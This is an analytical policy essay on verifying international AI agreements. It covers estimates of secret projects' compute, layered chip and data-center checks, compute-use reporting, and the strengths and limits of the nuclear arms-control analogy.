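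At first, progress therefore falls to a tenth of its earlier pace. It then partly recovers, because better software makes each remaining hour of chip time more productive. Eventually capability grows only as fast as the software improves, and the slowdown, *N*, settles at a value that follows from two quantities:

*N*¹⁺ᵇ = *k* × 10ᵇ

Here *k* is the factor by which research effort shrinks, and *b* measures how steeply software improvements get harder to find. If they do not get harder (*b* = 0), the slowdown equals *k*. If they get harder very steeply, the slowdown approaches the full factor of ten. As a hypothetical example, suppose research effort falls to a quarter (*k* = 4) and difficulty rises in proportion to the software's efficiency (*b* = 1). Then *N*² is 40, and the slowdown is about 6.3.

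The difficulty of improving software matters because a developer with fewer chips needs more efficient software to reach the same capability. At a sixfold slowdown, the software must be about 1.7 times as efficient, and those extra improvements are harder to find than the earlier ones.

Most of the uncertainty comes from not knowing how fast software is improving now. The group also had to poll AI researchers to estimate how much faster software would improve with more compute for experiments. If the cut came two years before AI could take over coding, the median slowdown would be closer to five. But in the calculation, the smaller developer never restarts training from scratch, which real developers sometimes do, so the true slowdown could be larger.

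The secret project in the scenario would have much less than a tenth of a typical rival's compute, and the sixfold figure can't simply be scaled up to cover that. The calculation assumes that research effort responds to compute in the same way across the whole range of the cut, which is already uncertain for a tenfold cut made today. The estimate supports the authors' view that a secret project would be slower, but doesn't show how much slower.

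A reader of the group's work objected that a secret project's absolute size could matter more than its share. The reader assumed that a human brain performs about 10¹⁵ operations per second, in which case 1.5 million H100-equivalents could run at least 1.5 million simulated brains. Nobody knows how to simulate brains that efficiently. But the group's argument does have a gap, because a project can lag behind its rivals and still build something dangerous.

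### Leaked algorithms and a broken deal

Larsen acknowledges that many members of the team had different intuitions about secret projects while writing the scenario, and that they remain substantially uncertain.

Algorithms might reach a secret project even if chips did not. Plan A makes no attempt to keep them secret. It would require companies to publish their research, and an international consortium would decide which methods were too dangerous to use. A secret project could read the same publications and ignore the ban. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* argues that a defector could gain a large advantage almost instantly by adopting all the forbidden methods together.

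The paper proposes getting most progress from more compute, because a secret project can copy a method but not a data center. It would also steer companies toward improvements that are hard to pass on, such as huge libraries of training tasks or software that depends on particular hardware. This approach would slow a secret project relative to everyone else, but it would also require building many more chips.

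Forethought considers those chips part of the danger because, if the agreement collapsed, the companies and countries that owned them could quickly use them for the forbidden research. The critique suggests that a single project that did this in secret might reach superintelligence within a week. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* also ranks the breakdown of the deal as a bigger and more neglected risk than a secret project. Governments could already see a breakdown, so detection would matter less than whether they could respond in time.

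Governments could avoid the buildup by limiting compute instead of algorithms, which Larsen thinks would be easier to enforce. But a hidden stock of chips would then matter more. A hundred thousand hidden chips would give little advantage in a world with hundreds of millions, but they might give a large one in a world that had dismantled its chip industry. The number of chips that monitors can safely miss therefore depends on how many the agreement leaves in use.

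In *Additional research for Plan A*, the project says in a reply that secret projects would be much more worrying if the agreement began deep into a takeoff. In the scenario, the agreement begins about a year before AI can automate coding.

A secret project might also steal a finished model and avoid much of the work. In the scenario, governments pause until they are confident they can prevent this, and resume in January 2030. Larsen says the date is not essential, but the plan relies to some extent on the governments eventually agreeing about whether theft is possible.

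In the scenario, the governments are very confident by 2040 that no secret project exists, partly because they have reliable lie detectors and can check AI work without exposing confidential data. The authors think monitors would very likely find a project of this size even without such advances, but are less sure of it.

### A simulated race between detection and evasion

Allison and Herzog modeled a similar contest in the nuclear field, between technologies that help a state acquire nuclear weapons unnoticed and technologies that help others catch it. An index tracks which side has the advantage. They assume that AI improves evasion along an S-shaped curve, slowly at first, then quickly, then leveling off, and that detection improves in steps.

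Allison and Herzog ran scenarios that varied how fast evasion improves and how much is invested in detection, and added up the risk that a state would get a weapon. The faster evasion improves, the less certain it is whether a program would be detected. They conclude that better detection may eventually not be enough unless governments also control the technologies that help states evade it.

Occasional improvements in detection have trouble keeping up with evasion that grows by a constant percentage each year. Suppose evasion grew by 20% a year, a rate chosen only for illustration, from the model's starting scores of 50 for detection and 20 for evasion. Evasion would catch up in about five years. A single improvement that raised detection to 75 would delay that by a little over two years. If evasion grew by 40% a year, the same improvement would delay it by only about 14 months.

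A simulation based on assumed values can't show that evasion is gaining on detection in either nuclear weapons or AI. But the arithmetic applies to any monitor that upgrades its methods occasionally while the activity it watches improves constantly, and a takeoff would be an extreme case of this.

### What layers of checks could reveal

Several researchers have proposed combining different kinds of checks so that an agreement does not depend on any single one. One design has six largely independent layers, three that involve hardware and three that rely on people.

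| Check | What it could reveal |
|---|---|
| Security features built into AI chips | Roughly where a chip is and, with some designs, what it has been doing |
| Network taps, which record data passing between chips | Whether the chips ran the work that their owner declared |
| Sensors that measure quantities such as power use | How hard the chips are working, and whether that fits the declared work |
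| Three layers that rely on people, including whistleblower programs | Undeclared projects, and what a project is for |

Each layer is meant to be strong enough to verify compliance on its own. Three checks that each caught half of all violations would together catch seven in eight if their misses were unrelated. But the hardware layers would miss some of the same violations, because they can monitor only the chips they are installed on. An undeclared site would escape all three, as the undeclared work at Tuwaitha in Iraq escaped the IAEA.

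This is another reason to track chips from the factory onward, as Scher and Thiergart recommend. If monitors know where nearly every chip is, they know roughly how large a secret project could be without finding it. The AI Futures estimate is essentially a guess at how many chips such a count would miss.

In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack (2025) finds workable ways to verify some international AI agreements but expects others to face severe political obstacles. Detailed rules for AI in mobile devices such as weapons would be especially difficult. Agreements about large data centers are more promising, and Harack argues that research now could reduce the cost of checking them and the security concerns.

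More layers also mean more false alarms. If each of six independent checks wrongly flagged 1% of compliant data centers, about 6% of those data centers would set off at least one alarm. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* points out that a failed check doesn't show what caused it. It might mean cheating, but a stray cosmic ray or a software error can produce the same result. The agreement would soon collapse if governments treated every error as a violation, but they couldn't excuse every mismatch as an error without losing the deterrent against cheating.

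The article cites the mistaken judgments about Iraq's weapons as a warning against escalating on ambiguous technical evidence. It recommends extensive testing so that both sides know what ordinary errors look like.

### How a data center could prove what it ran

Some of the most detailed designs are meant to show what the chips are doing, which satellite images don't show. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) describes a process that begins with devices on every cable that carries information into or out of a data center. The devices compute a hash of the data, a short fingerprint that would almost certainly change if anyone altered the data. An auditor can't read the data from the fingerprint.

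Later, the auditor picks some of the traffic and asks for the original data. The operator has to supply data that matches the fingerprint, so it can't make up a more convenient version. The data goes to a secure facility that checks it without revealing it to the auditor.

*A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (Cankaya, 2026) describes how that facility could repeat part of the computation and compare the results. If the data center claimed to be answering customers' questions with a particular model, the facility should get the same answers when it runs that model again. The evidence could link each run of a model to the hardware it used and when it took place.

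The inspected country and the inspecting country would each bring processors that it trusted and compare the outputs, so neither would have to trust the other's equipment. American and Chinese experts could check each other's data centers this way. The two rivals could verify that each was following a rule about how it uses its chips while keeping their models and customers' data confidential, which would remove one of the main objections to inspections.

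Other methods are less ready for this job. Confidential computing protects data from the machine's owner while a chip processes it, but *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026) explains that current versions are usually impractical for the most powerful models, whose weights take up several terabytes of memory. A computer can also produce a mathematical proof that it ran a particular calculation, without revealing the inputs. Producing such a proof used to take many orders of magnitude longer than the calculation itself, but researchers at the University of Illinois and elsewhere have been narrowing that gap over the past two years.

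### From designs to equipment

Engineers have begun to build some of this equipment. *The People Building a Way to Slow Down the AI Race* (Perrigo, 2026), published in TIME in August, describes a small group working on technology that could make a slowdown possible. One company, Amodo Design, has published a note on a first test of memory wiping, which clears a system's memory so that nothing undeclared remains. A first test of one component is far from a trial in a working data center with tens of thousands of chips and an operator who might want to cheat.

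Kokotajlo estimates that the initial hardware would cost less than $10 billion and add perhaps 0.1% to 1% to the cost of each new data center. If so, price would be a minor obstacle. Friedman points out in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that the AI Futures Project concedes that many essential systems do not exist yet.

Friedman also disputes that such a system could work without trust. Governments would still have to trust each other's first declarations of compute, the inspectors, the rules for classifying work and the bodies that settle disputes. They would also have to trust that inspectors were not spying. Even perfect monitoring gives neither country a reason to stay in the agreement if the balance of power changes. In Iran, for example, inspectors lost access through war and political decisions while their methods still worked.

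*Recent work on AI workload verification* (David (in Somerville), 2026) concluded on December 1 that the technical tools "aren't ready to deploy today". The post's author is not an expert and used AI agents heavily for the research, but the conclusion agrees with the project's own assessment, as reported by Friedman.

The post also says that if governments agreed to pause AI training now, they would probably have to shut data centers down and use inspectors and satellites to confirm it. The new tools would let the data centers reopen for permitted work. Outsiders can check a shutdown much more easily than a limit on use, because a closed data center stops giving off heat. A shutdown would be very expensive, but governments that signed an agreement today would have no way to verify a cheaper limit on use.

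### Publishing how much compute goes to research

Companies could start to reveal how they use their chips without waiting for an international agreement. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes that each company publish the share of its compute that goes to improving AI capabilities, perhaps every two weeks.

The company would first log all its work in GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is one AI chip used for one hour). Each research entry would record who ran the job, when, on what kind of chip, and with which code and data. The company would then convert the different chips to a common unit, sort the work into categories, and estimate how much capacity had been idle. The breakdown below is Dean and Larsen's example for a company that is not slowing down.

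| Use of compute | Share |
|---|---|
| Research to improve capabilities | 64% |
| Serving customers | 19% |
| Serving customers, where the results feed back into training | 2% |
| Checking for misuse | 4% |
| Other research | 4% |
| Idle | 7% |

In their example of a company that is pacing itself, capabilities research takes 20% and serving customers takes 51%. The company could keep all its chips and earn more from them while spending far less on building the next model.

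The log resembles the IAEA's material accounts because its entries must add up to a known total. A company with 100,000 chips has 33.6 million GPU-hours available every two weeks, and the log must account for all of them, including idle time. The log would show how much compute went into research, but not what the research discovered.

Classifying the work would be harder than counting it. Dean and Larsen count anything that improves capabilities as capabilities research, even if it also makes AI safer, but they admit that this is hard to define crisply and that many cases are borderline. To let readers judge how the company draws the line, each report would describe a random sample of perhaps 30 projects that the company had classed as not improving capabilities. Projects that used more compute would be more likely to be chosen. If a tenth of the compute used by projects in this class had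 in fact gone to capabilities research, the sample would include at least one such project about 96% of the time, though someone would still have to recognize it from the description.

An outside auditor would verify each report, and the report would also have to include an estimated error rate and any discrepancies the auditor could not resolve. Dean and Larsen want false reports to carry real penalties, which could be done by making the figures part of a company's financial disclosures. They accept that executives might still lie or employees might hide work from them, but they expect the legal risk to make chief executives and boards check their own companies much more carefully.

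If a company moved chips from serving customers to research, the change should show up in the next report or two. The logs would also record when an AI agent had started a research job, so an auditor who could read them might be able to measure what share of the research was run by AI agents. The proposed public report does not include that figure.

Even a report every two weeks could be late. Anthropic's waiting period is 14 days, and a report covering those days could not come out until they were over.

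## Which AI activities match which weapons cases, and where the comparison fails

Nearly every check proposed for AI would require a company or government to give outsiders access to things like its chip inventory, data centers or logs. Two political science theories about when states agree to such openness help explain why the IAEA can inspect enrichment plants while the Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors. Their implications for AI are mixed.

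### Telling uses apart

Almost every technology has both military and civilian uses, so being dual-use can't explain why states manage to control some technologies and not others. Vaynman and Volpe (2023) argue in *Dual Use Deception* that two other properties matter, distinguishability and integration. Distinguishability is how easily an observer can tell military use from civilian use. It depends on what the technology looks like, how states develop and deploy it, and how fast they can convert the civilian version to military use. Integration is how widely the armed forces and the economy use the technology.

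If a technology's military and civilian uses look alike, states need closer inspections to catch cheating. If a technology has many uses, closer inspections are riskier, because an inspector who comes to check one thing will see many others. States can often cope with one of these problems, but Vaynman and Volpe call the combination a "dead zone" for arms control.

| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
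| **Easy to tell military from civilian** | Long-range missiles since about 1970 | Warships, combat aircraft |
| **Hard to tell military from civilian** | Nuclear technology | Biotechnology since 1953, drones, cyber weapons and, they expect, AI |

They tested the theory on 24 technologies. Of the five in the dead zone, only biotechnology led to an arms control agreement, the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no verification system.

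Civilian and military uses of nuclear technology are also hard to tell apart, but the technology has few uses, so an inspector in an enrichment plant learns little about a country's tanks or aircraft. In 1967 West German officials worried that the Soviet Union would use IAEA inspectors for industrial espionage, but their worry was limited to the nuclear industry. An American official said that year that outsiders could often find a nuclear plant, but "what goes on in those facilities is usually impossible to determine without inspection". The same is true of AI data centers today.

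Vaynman and Volpe expect efforts to control AI to face "insurmountable challenges". Military AI will probably look like civilian AI until someone examines its inner workings, and states will refuse to allow that because the same software supports many other activities.

That forecast is too strong for AI chips. The study covers weapons and the vehicles that carry them, but Vaynman and Volpe deliberately left out components such as microprocessors. They say that no international agreement limits the technologies they left out, but also that states had little to gain from limiting them. Past cases therefore don't show what would happen if two rivals both wanted to limit chips.

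The forecast may be too mild for research and internal deployment, though, because the same model on the same chips may both serve customers and help build its successor.

### Why proving compliance exposes secrets

In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue that the real obstacle to arms deals is what inspectors would learn besides whether a state is cheating. Weapons are expensive, so two rivals should usually be able to find a deal that leaves both better off. The lack of deals is often blamed on fear of secret cheating, but a state that wants to be believed can let the other side inspect. A deal needs enough openness to deter cheating, but not so much that the other side could exploit what it sees. Sometimes no level of openness meets both conditions.

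They work through the argument in a mathematical model in which one state might arm secretly and another watches it. Leaving out the discounting of future gains, the first state keeps to the deal if:

*S* × [*λ* + *τ*(1 − *λ*)] ≥ *λG* − *k*

Here *S* is the most the deal can offer the state and *G* is what the new weapons would be worth to it, both measured relative to what the state would have after being caught. An attempt to arm costs *k* and has a chance *λ* of succeeding before the other side can react. If it doesn't succeed at once, monitors have a chance *τ* of noticing it.

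The table uses invented values (*S* = 10 and *G* = 30) to show how good the monitors have to be. Its last column extends the model to an activity that makes money.

| Chance that an attempt succeeds at once | Detection needed if an attempt costs 1 | Detection needed if an attempt earns 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 11% | 33% |
| 20% | 38% | 63% |
| 30% | 71% | 100% |

The faster a state can arm, the more reliable the monitors must be. They must be more reliable still if the forbidden activity pays for itself, as AI research may when it leads to products a company can sell. Coe and Vaynman assume that arming is purely an expense, and acknowledge that their model does not cover deals that restrict valuable civilian activity. The model therefore probably makes an AI agreement look easier than it would be.

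The main version of the model also leaves out false alarms. Coe and Vaynman note that frequent false alarms make a deal harder to sustain, because a state that complied might still be punished.

This problem contributed to the false alarm over Iraq's weapons in 2002. To confirm that Iraq had given up its weapons programs, inspectors needed access to Saddam Hussein's palaces and to the Special Security Office, which had hidden those programs and also guarded Saddam. The CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams while the United States was trying to help his opponents overthrow him. Iraq obstructed the inspections that most threatened his safety, and American officials took the obstruction as a sign of hidden weapons.

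Negotiators can sometimes limit how much an inspection reveals. In the early 1980s the United States proposed inspections "anytime, anywhere" to verify a ban on intermediate-range missiles. The Soviet Union refused, and American officials eventually realized they could not accept them at their own sites either. The 1987 treaty used a narrower method, a sensor at a missile factory that could show whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing the technical details of the others. Engineers who want to fingerprint the data entering and leaving a data center are trying to do something similar for AI.

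The choice of what to limit also affects how much inspections would reveal. Coe and Vaynman compare a ban on producing fissile material with a ban on turning it into weapons. Production takes place in a few large plants, but weaponization could take place at many military bases, where inspectors would see much more that a state wants to hide. They point out that the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran provided for close monitoring of reactors and centrifuge plants but no monitoring of military bases where Iran had reportedly tested explosives.

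By the same reasoning, a limit on chips should be easier to agree on than a limit on algorithms. An inspector needs delivery records and access to the racks to count chips, but would have to read some of a company's most valuable code to find out which training methods it uses.

### Better sensors or separate activities

Vaynman co-wrote both papers, but they differ on how the missile agreements of the 1970s became possible. In 1964 the United States proposed a freeze on ballistic missiles and asked for inspections, which the Soviet Union rejected. By the 1970s the two sides could agree to missile limits without inspectors.

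Coe and Vaynman credit better satellites, but Vaynman and Volpe think the rockets themselves had changed. In the early 1960s the Soviet Union used the same boosters and launch sites for its space program and its missiles. Later it put the missiles in underground silos, while its space rockets grew larger and kept using well-known launch sites, so American analysts could tell the two apart.

If that explanation is right, governments could make AI easier to monitor without inventing better sensors. They could, for example, require developers to do large-scale research in designated data centers and serve customers from others. An unusual load at a site reserved for customers could then be a sign of hidden research. Developers would probably object to losing the freedom to move chips to wherever they are most useful, but the same freedom lets them shift compute into research unseen.

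### Matching activities to cases

The table pairs six AI activities with the weapons cases they most resemble. The pairings are judgments based on how visible each activity is, not how dangerous it is.

| AI activity | Closest weapons case | Why they are alike | Where the match fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building data centers | An operating plutonium reactor | Both are large, take a long time to build and give off heat that is hard to hide | A reactor has few possible products. A data center can do almost any kind of computing |
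| Acquiring chips | Iraq's import of growth media | Foreign suppliers keep records that the buyer can't alter | Iraq's hospitals needed only small amounts. Ordinary companies buy chips in huge numbers, and a developer can also rent them |
| Large training runs | Enrichment at a known plant | Outsiders can see the building but need access to learn what it is making | The product is a file, which inspectors can't weigh, and several sites can share the work |
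| Algorithm research | Iran's weapon design work | A small group can do it in ordinary offices, largely by calculation | A weapon design can't replace uranium, but a better algorithm can replace chips |
| Automated research | Biopreparat | The work goes on inside a real civilian industry and uses the same equipment | Biopreparat denied its purpose and needed tens of thousands of people. AI developers announce their purpose and may need fewer people as they succeed |
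| Internal deployment | Iran's enriched uranium since June 2025 | Outsiders know it exists but can't see what its owner is doing with it | Uranium can only be in one place. A developer can run many copies of a model at once |

Biopreparat is an imperfect match because Western governments had to discover what it was for, whereas Anthropic and OpenAI say openly that they want to automate AI research. This difference helps observers, who still don't know the scale or speed of the work but could measure both if they had access.

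### Chips have many uses and are not radioactive

AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* says that basing AI policy on the nuclear analogy is "conceptually flawed", mainly because AI is a general-purpose technology. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history and finds the same objection across this literature. One of those works adds that chips are harder to detect than uranium because they give off no radiation.

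These differences matter less for finding a project than for inspecting it. Inspectors can monitor enriched uranium despite its legitimate uses because states let them into the plants. Outsiders can find large numbers of chips by the heat they give off.

The greater difficulty is inspecting a data center from the inside. While an enrichment plant holds the secrets of one industry, a data center may hold the models of several AI developers and the private data of their customers, who could include banks, hospitals and government departments. Vaynman and Volpe describe this as the problem of integration.

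Monitors could limit the exposure without losing much coverage by inspecting only the largest sites and using the confidential checking equipment that engineers are now developing.

### Software progress lowers the amount of compute needed

The IAEA can keep the same definition of a significant quantity for decades, but software progress would make an AI compute threshold outdated much sooner.

Suppose the compute needed for some dangerous capability falls by two-thirds each year, and a hidden project has a hundredth of what it would need today. If the project could keep up with the best methods, it would have enough after a little over four years without adding a chip, or after ten months if software improved five times as fast. Both rates are invented, but the example shows why a stock of chips that monitors can safely ignore now might matter later.

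A milder version of this happened in the nuclear field when states moved to centrifuges, which made enrichment plants harder to find. But centrifuges did not reduce the amount of uranium a bomb needs, so inspectors could still monitor the material.

Regulators could keep lowering the compute threshold. Each reduction would bring in smaller data centers, which are more numerous and less likely to be working on frontier AI. Monitoring would become more expensive and would expose the secrets of more unrelated businesses.

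A limit on chips would also slow the research that could make the limit obsolete, if that research depends on large experiments. Whether it does may be the most important technical uncertainty in the comparison. If small experiments are enough, monitoring chips would provide much weaker protection than monitoring uranium.

### A stolen model leaves nothing missing

IAEA inspectors can detect theft because the stolen uranium is no longer where it should be. If someone copies an AI model, the original is still there, so the accounts still balance. Material accounting can therefore work for chips but not for models.

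The release of a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, has no direct nuclear parallel, according to one of the works in Hatz's review. Once anyone can download a model, controls on the chips that trained it come too late. Sherman (2026) notes in *Why AI models like Claude Fable and Mythos defy traditional export control* that export controls have historically fared far worse on software and data, which can be copied, than on physical goods.

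Soviet spies also stole nuclear secrets from the Manhattan Project, the American program that built the first atomic bombs. According to Hatz, the philosopher Toby Ord concludes from this that key AI ideas would leak even from a project as secure as Los Alamos, and that rival teams would stay close behind. But the Soviet Union still had to build reactors after it obtained the designs, while a thief who steals a finished AI model skips the most expensive step.

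The thief would still need chips to use the model on a large scale. Someone with a copy of OpenAI's model but few chips could not have run the thousands of agents that solved the Navier–Stokes problem. Counting chips therefore limits what a thief could do with a stolen model, but it would not reveal the theft.

### Companies advertise

The leading role of private companies in AI mostly helps outside observers, because companies tell customers and investors much that a weapons ministry would keep secret. Many authors see the same role as an obstacle to governing AI, in contrast to nuclear technology, which states controlled from the start.

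Coe and Vaynman describe a country with a free press, where the sites to be inspected belong to civilian firms with no role in security. Inspections there pose little military risk because much of what inspectors would see is already public or has no military value. American AI companies partly fit this description, but less so the more work they do for the armed forces.

Openness can also make agreements harder to reach if only one side is open. During the Cold War, the United States thought its openness gave the Soviet Union an advantage, so it asked for inspections, which the Soviet Union resisted. Something similar could happen if China learned much about American AI from public sources and the United States learned less about Chinese AI.

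Companies also advertise selectively. They have strong reasons to publicize a new data center or an impressive proof, but much weaker reasons to explain how they train their models, as Anthropic's redactions to METR's assessment showed.

### AI has no test explosion

A nuclear test shows that a state can build a working bomb. Seismic stations in many countries record it, so even governments that otherwise disagree can usually agree that it happened. AI has no equivalent event, so a developer could cross an important research threshold while carrying on with its normal business.

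The difference matters less for early warning than one might expect, because a test comes at the end of a weapons program, too late to prevent the first bomb. States can also build weapons without testing them, as South Africa did when it built six without a confirmed test.

A nuclear test ends debate over whether earlier signs pointed to a weapons program. Without an equivalent event for AI, officials could keep disagreeing about whether a takeoff had begun until well after it had, as they did for years about the cause of the anthrax deaths in Sverdlovsk.

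Some AI results, such as the Navier–Stokes solution, act as public demonstrations. But OpenAI chose to publish that solution, whereas a state that sets off a large underground explosion can't choose whether seismometers record it.

Vaynman and Volpe suggest that for technologies in the dead zone, states should try to regulate what others do with the technology instead of who has it, because they can observe the effects of its use. They admit that states would then respond only after the damage was done. This approach might work for cyberattacks carried out by AI, but it would not help much with automated research, which may have no visible effect outside the company until its results are in use.

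### Progress may outrun inspections

Between the world wars, the great powers limited battleships without inspectors. A battleship took years to build in a shipyard that spies could watch, and the British Admiralty thought it would soon hear of any violation. The same governments failed to limit military aircraft. Factories that made civilian planes could quickly switch to bombers, and Britain refused inspections that might have reassured the other governments, partly because they would have revealed how weak its forces were.

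A large data center resembles a battleship because it takes months or years to build and observers can follow its construction. Moving chips from serving customers to research resembles converting an aircraft factory to military production, but it could be much faster.

A data center could keep continuous logs, so monitors would not have to rely on periodic visits. If it started early enough, an agreement that slowed AI progress would also give monitors more time, because fewer important changes would happen between reports.

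Institutions are harder to speed up. After inspectors discovered Iraq's secret enrichment, governments took six years to agree on the Additional Protocol. A monitoring system that took that long to correct its first serious mistake would be far too slow for the takeoff that Chan and colleagues illustrate, even if its sensors reported every hour.

### Fixing one problem can worsen another

Daley's main argument is that these difficulties make each other worse. Stronger checks reveal more secrets. If negotiators weaken the checks to protect those secrets, they leave more doubt, which domestic opponents of the deal can use to demand stronger checks.

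As AI improves, monitors can learn more from the data they collect. This helps them detect cheating, but it also helps them infer things the other side never meant to reveal. A government that agrees to share readings of a data center's power use can't be sure what a more capable system could work out from them a year later.

Daley's proposed system is meant to contain this. Laboratories, cloud providers and operators of large clusters would keep records that show any tampering. A jointly run technical body would receive only specified reports of chip use and compare them with chip inventories. It could ask for access to a site if the evidence pointed to a violation, and both governments would agree beforehand on what counts as a serious breach. These arrangements would leave fewer decisions to make in a crisis. However, the system would depend on other countries that host chips, which the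 two-country version leaves out.

### How much weight the analogy can bear

Several nuclear policy specialists think that people who work on AI rely too much on the analogy. Gibbons's *The Manhattan Project Mindset* (2026) warns that the analogy is misdirecting AI policy. The *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* (2024) accepts that it offers some lessons but quickly turns to the differences.

In 2026, Christopher LaRoche and Ankit Panda wrote a Foreign Affairs essay on the problems with comparing AI to nuclear weapons. *The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy* (LaRoche and Panda 2026), a podcast episode from the following month, argues that governing AI at home is harder and more urgent than creating international frameworks. This fits the evidence on detection, since a foreign inspector cannot check a company's research if the company's own government has never required it to keep the relevant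 records.

Yet Panda and McKeon consider verification one area where the "troubled" analogy is still useful. They advise AI specialists to settle definitions, avoid planning only for the worst case, and do the technical work before a political opportunity appears. They also propose an exchange between experts. The United States and the Soviet Union did something similar in two joint experiments on verifying nuclear tests.

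Supporters of the comparison also set limits on it. Baker thinks verifying an AI treaty could become about as manageable as verifying a nuclear one, but only if governments concentrate on chips and develop the methods in advance. Daley calls the analogy "methodological, not strategic". People can learn from nuclear history how to think about evidence and access, but some nuclear agreements also depended on each side accepting that it could not escape the other's weapons. A country that hopes to win an AI race permanently has not accepted a comparable vulnerability.

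Hatz argues that the comparison can be useful even where the two technologies differ. It supplies concepts such as deterrence, shows which policies failed, and makes ambitious proposals easier to discuss. Even if an IAEA for AI would not work, finding out why would be useful. Her argument is persuasive, but her review covers only works that draw on nuclear history to make recommendations about AI, so it probably leaves out most people who found the comparison useless.

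The two camps disagree less than their papers' titles suggest. Most of the critics object to copying nuclear institutions or strategy, while Baker and Daley mainly borrow ways of judging what an observer can know.

### Deterrence requires rivals to see each other's projects

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, adapts mutual assured destruction, the Cold War idea that neither side would attack because the other could still destroy it. In its version, mutual assured AI malfunction, a state that tried to dominate through superintelligence could expect rivals to attack the infrastructure it needed. Hatz says the aim is to deter any one country from trying to take control.

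The threat works only if rivals can see the project in time. In the nuclear version, a state responds to an attack it can hardly fail to notice, but in the AI version it must act before the rival succeeds, based on evidence of what the rival is about to do. The threat would do little to deter a government that believed it could hide its project.

Rivals can see the data centers, but without knowing what the chips are doing, they would find it much harder to decide when to attack. They might wait for certainty until it is too late, or act on suspicion and start a conflict over a false alarm.

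Inspections could reduce that uncertainty, but they would also show a potential attacker which buildings and power supplies mattered most. States might therefore resist the openness that would make this kind of deterrence safer, as Iraq resisted inspections of Saddam's palaces.

Even with good access, a government might not know when to act. METR's staff worked inside Anthropic with the company's cooperation, and their estimate of how much its progress had sped up still covered a wide range. A foreign government deciding whether to attack a data center would probably know less.
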